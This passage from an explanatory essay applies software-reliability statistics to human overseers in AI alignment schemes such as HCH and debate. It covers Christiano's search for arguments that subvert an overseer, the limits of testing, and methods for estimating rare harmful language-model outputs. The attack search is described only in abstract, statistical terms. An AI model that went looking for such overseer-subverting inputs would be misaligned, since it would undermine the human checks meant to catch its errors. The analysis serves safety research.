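The result is an upper bound, which can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that didn't appear in trials, and that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If an overseer has answered 300 questions without an error, the upper bound on the overseer's error rate is 1%, but an analyst with good reason to expect a rate of 0.04% shouldn't switch to 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information.

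### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers faced the same problem when aircraft began to be controlled by computers. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years.

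Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Extrapolating from the first six fixes to one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

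Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. As with Christiano's three copies, joint failures are extremely rare if the versions fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

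A test can't establish independence at very low failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. An analyst who assumes low dependence between two checkers because they have never failed together could make the same mistake.

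Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a clean record gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. If we apply the formula to answers instead of hours, 30,000 correct answers would give Hugh an even chance of getting the next 30,000 right, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of answering correctly in all 1.1 billion consultations in cousin_it's tree.

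An observer with relevant knowledge can draw stronger conclusions from testing. Suppose an analyst treats HEART's nominal rate for type G, 0.0004, as if it were a record of one error in 2,500 answers. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model, 30,000 correct answers would lower her estimate to one error in 32,500. But prior knowledge can't provide most of the support for a conclusion unless it is already very strong. For example, engineers who test a system for a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably last a million only if they essentially believed that before the test.

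A good record for the method that produced a system adds little evidence that the system is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a training course had produced ten extremely reliable overseers out of ten, the next graduate would have an 11 in 12 chance of being extremely reliable.

Bridge builders can gain confidence by making a structure much stronger than it needs to be. This doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much strain. People fail in both ways. If Hugh does well when he is exhausted, he will probably do well when he is rested. But his success with hard arguments doesn't show that he will notice the flaw in an argument that depends on his mistaken belief about steel in the cold.

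One response is to design systems that don't need such reliable parts. Under British nuclear guidance, analysts were never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, a limit similar to the floors that HRA analysts use for people. A plant that needs a lower overall risk must therefore have separate safety systems.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that their basic message was still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Longer tests made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

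### Christiano's search for attacks

Christiano proposed testing a careful overseer by searching for inputs that make him stop cooperating. His overseer is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher, briefed on every problem that others can think of. One person writing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year. Ten people would produce about 2 million a year and need 50 years to reach 100 million.

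Christiano named several shortcuts. One run of the process that generates queries can produce many queries, and the overseer only has to see those that might be attacks. He also guessed that even slight selection would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If so, the 50 years would shrink to between five years and a few weeks. Dedicated teams could do the work while they collected training data.

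He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought people could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries containing no attack, "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and unsure where in between attacks would appear.

The table shows what random searches of different sizes would establish if they found no failures. The third column gives the number of bits of selection at which the limit on an opponent's chance of success reaches 1. The last column assumes ten people and no shortcuts.

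| Clean queries | 95% upper bound on the share that are attacks | Bits of selection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 4 working days |
| 2 million | 1 in 670,000 | 19 | 1 year |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 25 | 50 years |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ years |

If a search of 100 million queries found no attacks, a weak opponent who drew a million candidates from the same mix would have at most a 3% chance of finding one. But each extra bit of protection doubles the number of queries needed, and this search is already too small to rule out an attack given the 33 bits of selection that could build up over ten levels of HCH.

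The shortcuts also make it harder to interpret a test that finds no failures. Suppose a team writes a million queries designed to be attacks and none works. If successful attacks are 100 times as common among the team's queries as among random ones, this is as much evidence of safety as 100 million random queries with no failures. But the result is almost no evidence if the team has overlooked the only kind of argument that works. Nobody can measure the factor of 100 before finding some successful attacks.

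Christiano acknowledged that 30 seconds may also be too short. A team that spent an hour on each query, perhaps to write a three-page argument, would produce 1/120 as many.

### People remember and get tired

Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that engineers could test to extreme levels of reliability. It rarely receives an input but can process each one very quickly. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers would need about 1.3 years of testing to show that its chance of failure during a 10-hour mission is one in a billion. Hugh may also receive only one question a day, but if he needs a day to answer it in real work, he needs a day to answer it in a test.

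A tester can't restore Hugh to his original state between questions either. If she repeats a question, he may remember his first answer. If she tries a slightly better version of an argument that failed to persuade him, he may already be suspicious. Every copy in HCH starts fresh, but by the end of the test the real Hugh has answered 30,000 questions and may be more skilled or more bored than the copies. Butler and Finelli warned that measuring a failure rate that changes over time takes even more testing, because testers have to measure it at each point.

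Tiredness also makes mistakes cluster. Suppose Hugh answers 300 questions a day for 100 days without a mistake. If the answers are independent, the rule of three puts his error rate below 1 in 10,000. But suppose he makes mistakes only on bad days, when he gets 1 answer in 10 wrong. The test then amounts to about 100 independent trials rather than 30,000, and bad days could still make up 3% of his working days. His average error rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the bound.

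Using more people shortens the test but changes what it measures. If 100 overseers each answer 300 questions correctly, their average error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but the upper bound on any one overseer's error rate is still 1%. This may be enough for an employer who assigns questions to the group at random, but not for HCH, where every copy has the same person's weaknesses.

### Questions with no known answer

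A tester has to know whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli noted that checking a program's answer can take much longer than running the program. For many questions an overseer might face, nobody knows the right answer.

Wei Dai asked this about ε in a comment on Irving's post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Irving's first suggestion was to check the human's answers against those of a larger, more expert team.

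The team's own mistakes limit how small an ε this can show. If the team is wrong on 1 question in 1,000, it will wrongly mark down a perfect overseer about 30 times in 30,000 questions, and someone has to settle every disagreement. Shared mistakes are worse, because they don't show up as disagreements. Suppose the overseer is wrong on 1% of questions, and the team gives the same wrong answer on half of those. If the team makes no other mistakes, the comparison will put his error rate at 0.5%. The comparison could also take far too much work. If five experts each spent a week on each of 30,000 questions, they would need about 3,000 years of work in total.

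Irving also suggested setting ε as high as possible while still letting the debate system make progress. A larger ε lets Bob reject more of the human's answers, which makes the system safer but less useful. Irving expected developers to set other safety parameters the same way when more safety means less capability. But if the highest workable setting is 1% and the human is wrong on 2% of the questions, developers won't learn from the tuning that the human's error rate is above ε.

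Testers could instead use only questions with known answers, but these may be easier than the rest or cover different subjects. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that software tests predict reliability in use only if the test cases are representative.

Christiano's search partly avoids the problem. A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to see that Hugh has stopped cooperating, especially if he becomes openly hostile. She would find it much harder to notice that an argument had persuaded him to give subtly bad advice.

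### Estimating rare failures in AI models

AI developers have a similar problem, because a language model may face billions of queries after being tested on only a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its probability of producing a bad answer, even if the first answer was harmless. They either ask the model the same query many times or get the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. They then use the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger sample will be.

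The prediction relies on the largest probability rising in a regular way as the sample grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a bad answer 1 time in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the sample, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a bad answer 1 time in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 will do so 1 time in 10.

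Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. They assumed that test and later queries came from the same distribution, and they didn't study opponents who adapt to the model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a different shortcut to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single query. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy and correct for the alteration. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those 50 is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original, the estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates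 matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A tester can't use either method directly on a person. She can't ask Hugh the same question 10,000 times as if it were new, or read the probability of each possible answer from his brain. She also can't make a more careless copy of him and calculate how much more likely each mistake has become.

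She could look for signs that he nearly made a mistake, such as hesitation or low confidence, and extrapolate from those. This might work for someone like Ruth if her attention visibly wanders before she makes a mistake. It would fail for Martin, who is just as confident about the drug he gets wrong as about the others. His chance of failure is 0 on every other prescription, so there is no gradual increase to extrapolate from.

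The methods could work on an AI model that imitates Hugh, which developers may use instead of Hugh himself. The results would then describe the model. They would apply to Hugh only if the model accurately copied his rare mistakes, and it has the fewest examples of those.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without observing one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes the plan. An algorithm would make the estimate from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and would not rely on the model behaving similarly on new and tested inputs. For a simple type of neural network with random weights and inputs, ARC already has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

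Trained models are much harder, because training gives them structure that such a method would miss. ARC plans to watch the training and record the structure as it forms, partly because cryptography suggests someone could hide it in the finished weights. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC also hasn't worked out how to handle realistic inputs.

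If the method worked, it could in principle estimate failure rates far too low for any test to measure, perhaps even the 1 in 10³⁰ that would cover 100 bits of selection. Like an HEP, the estimate would still be an average over a chosen distribution of inputs. To apply the method to Hugh, researchers would need a complete description of his brain and probably a record of how he learned everything he believes.
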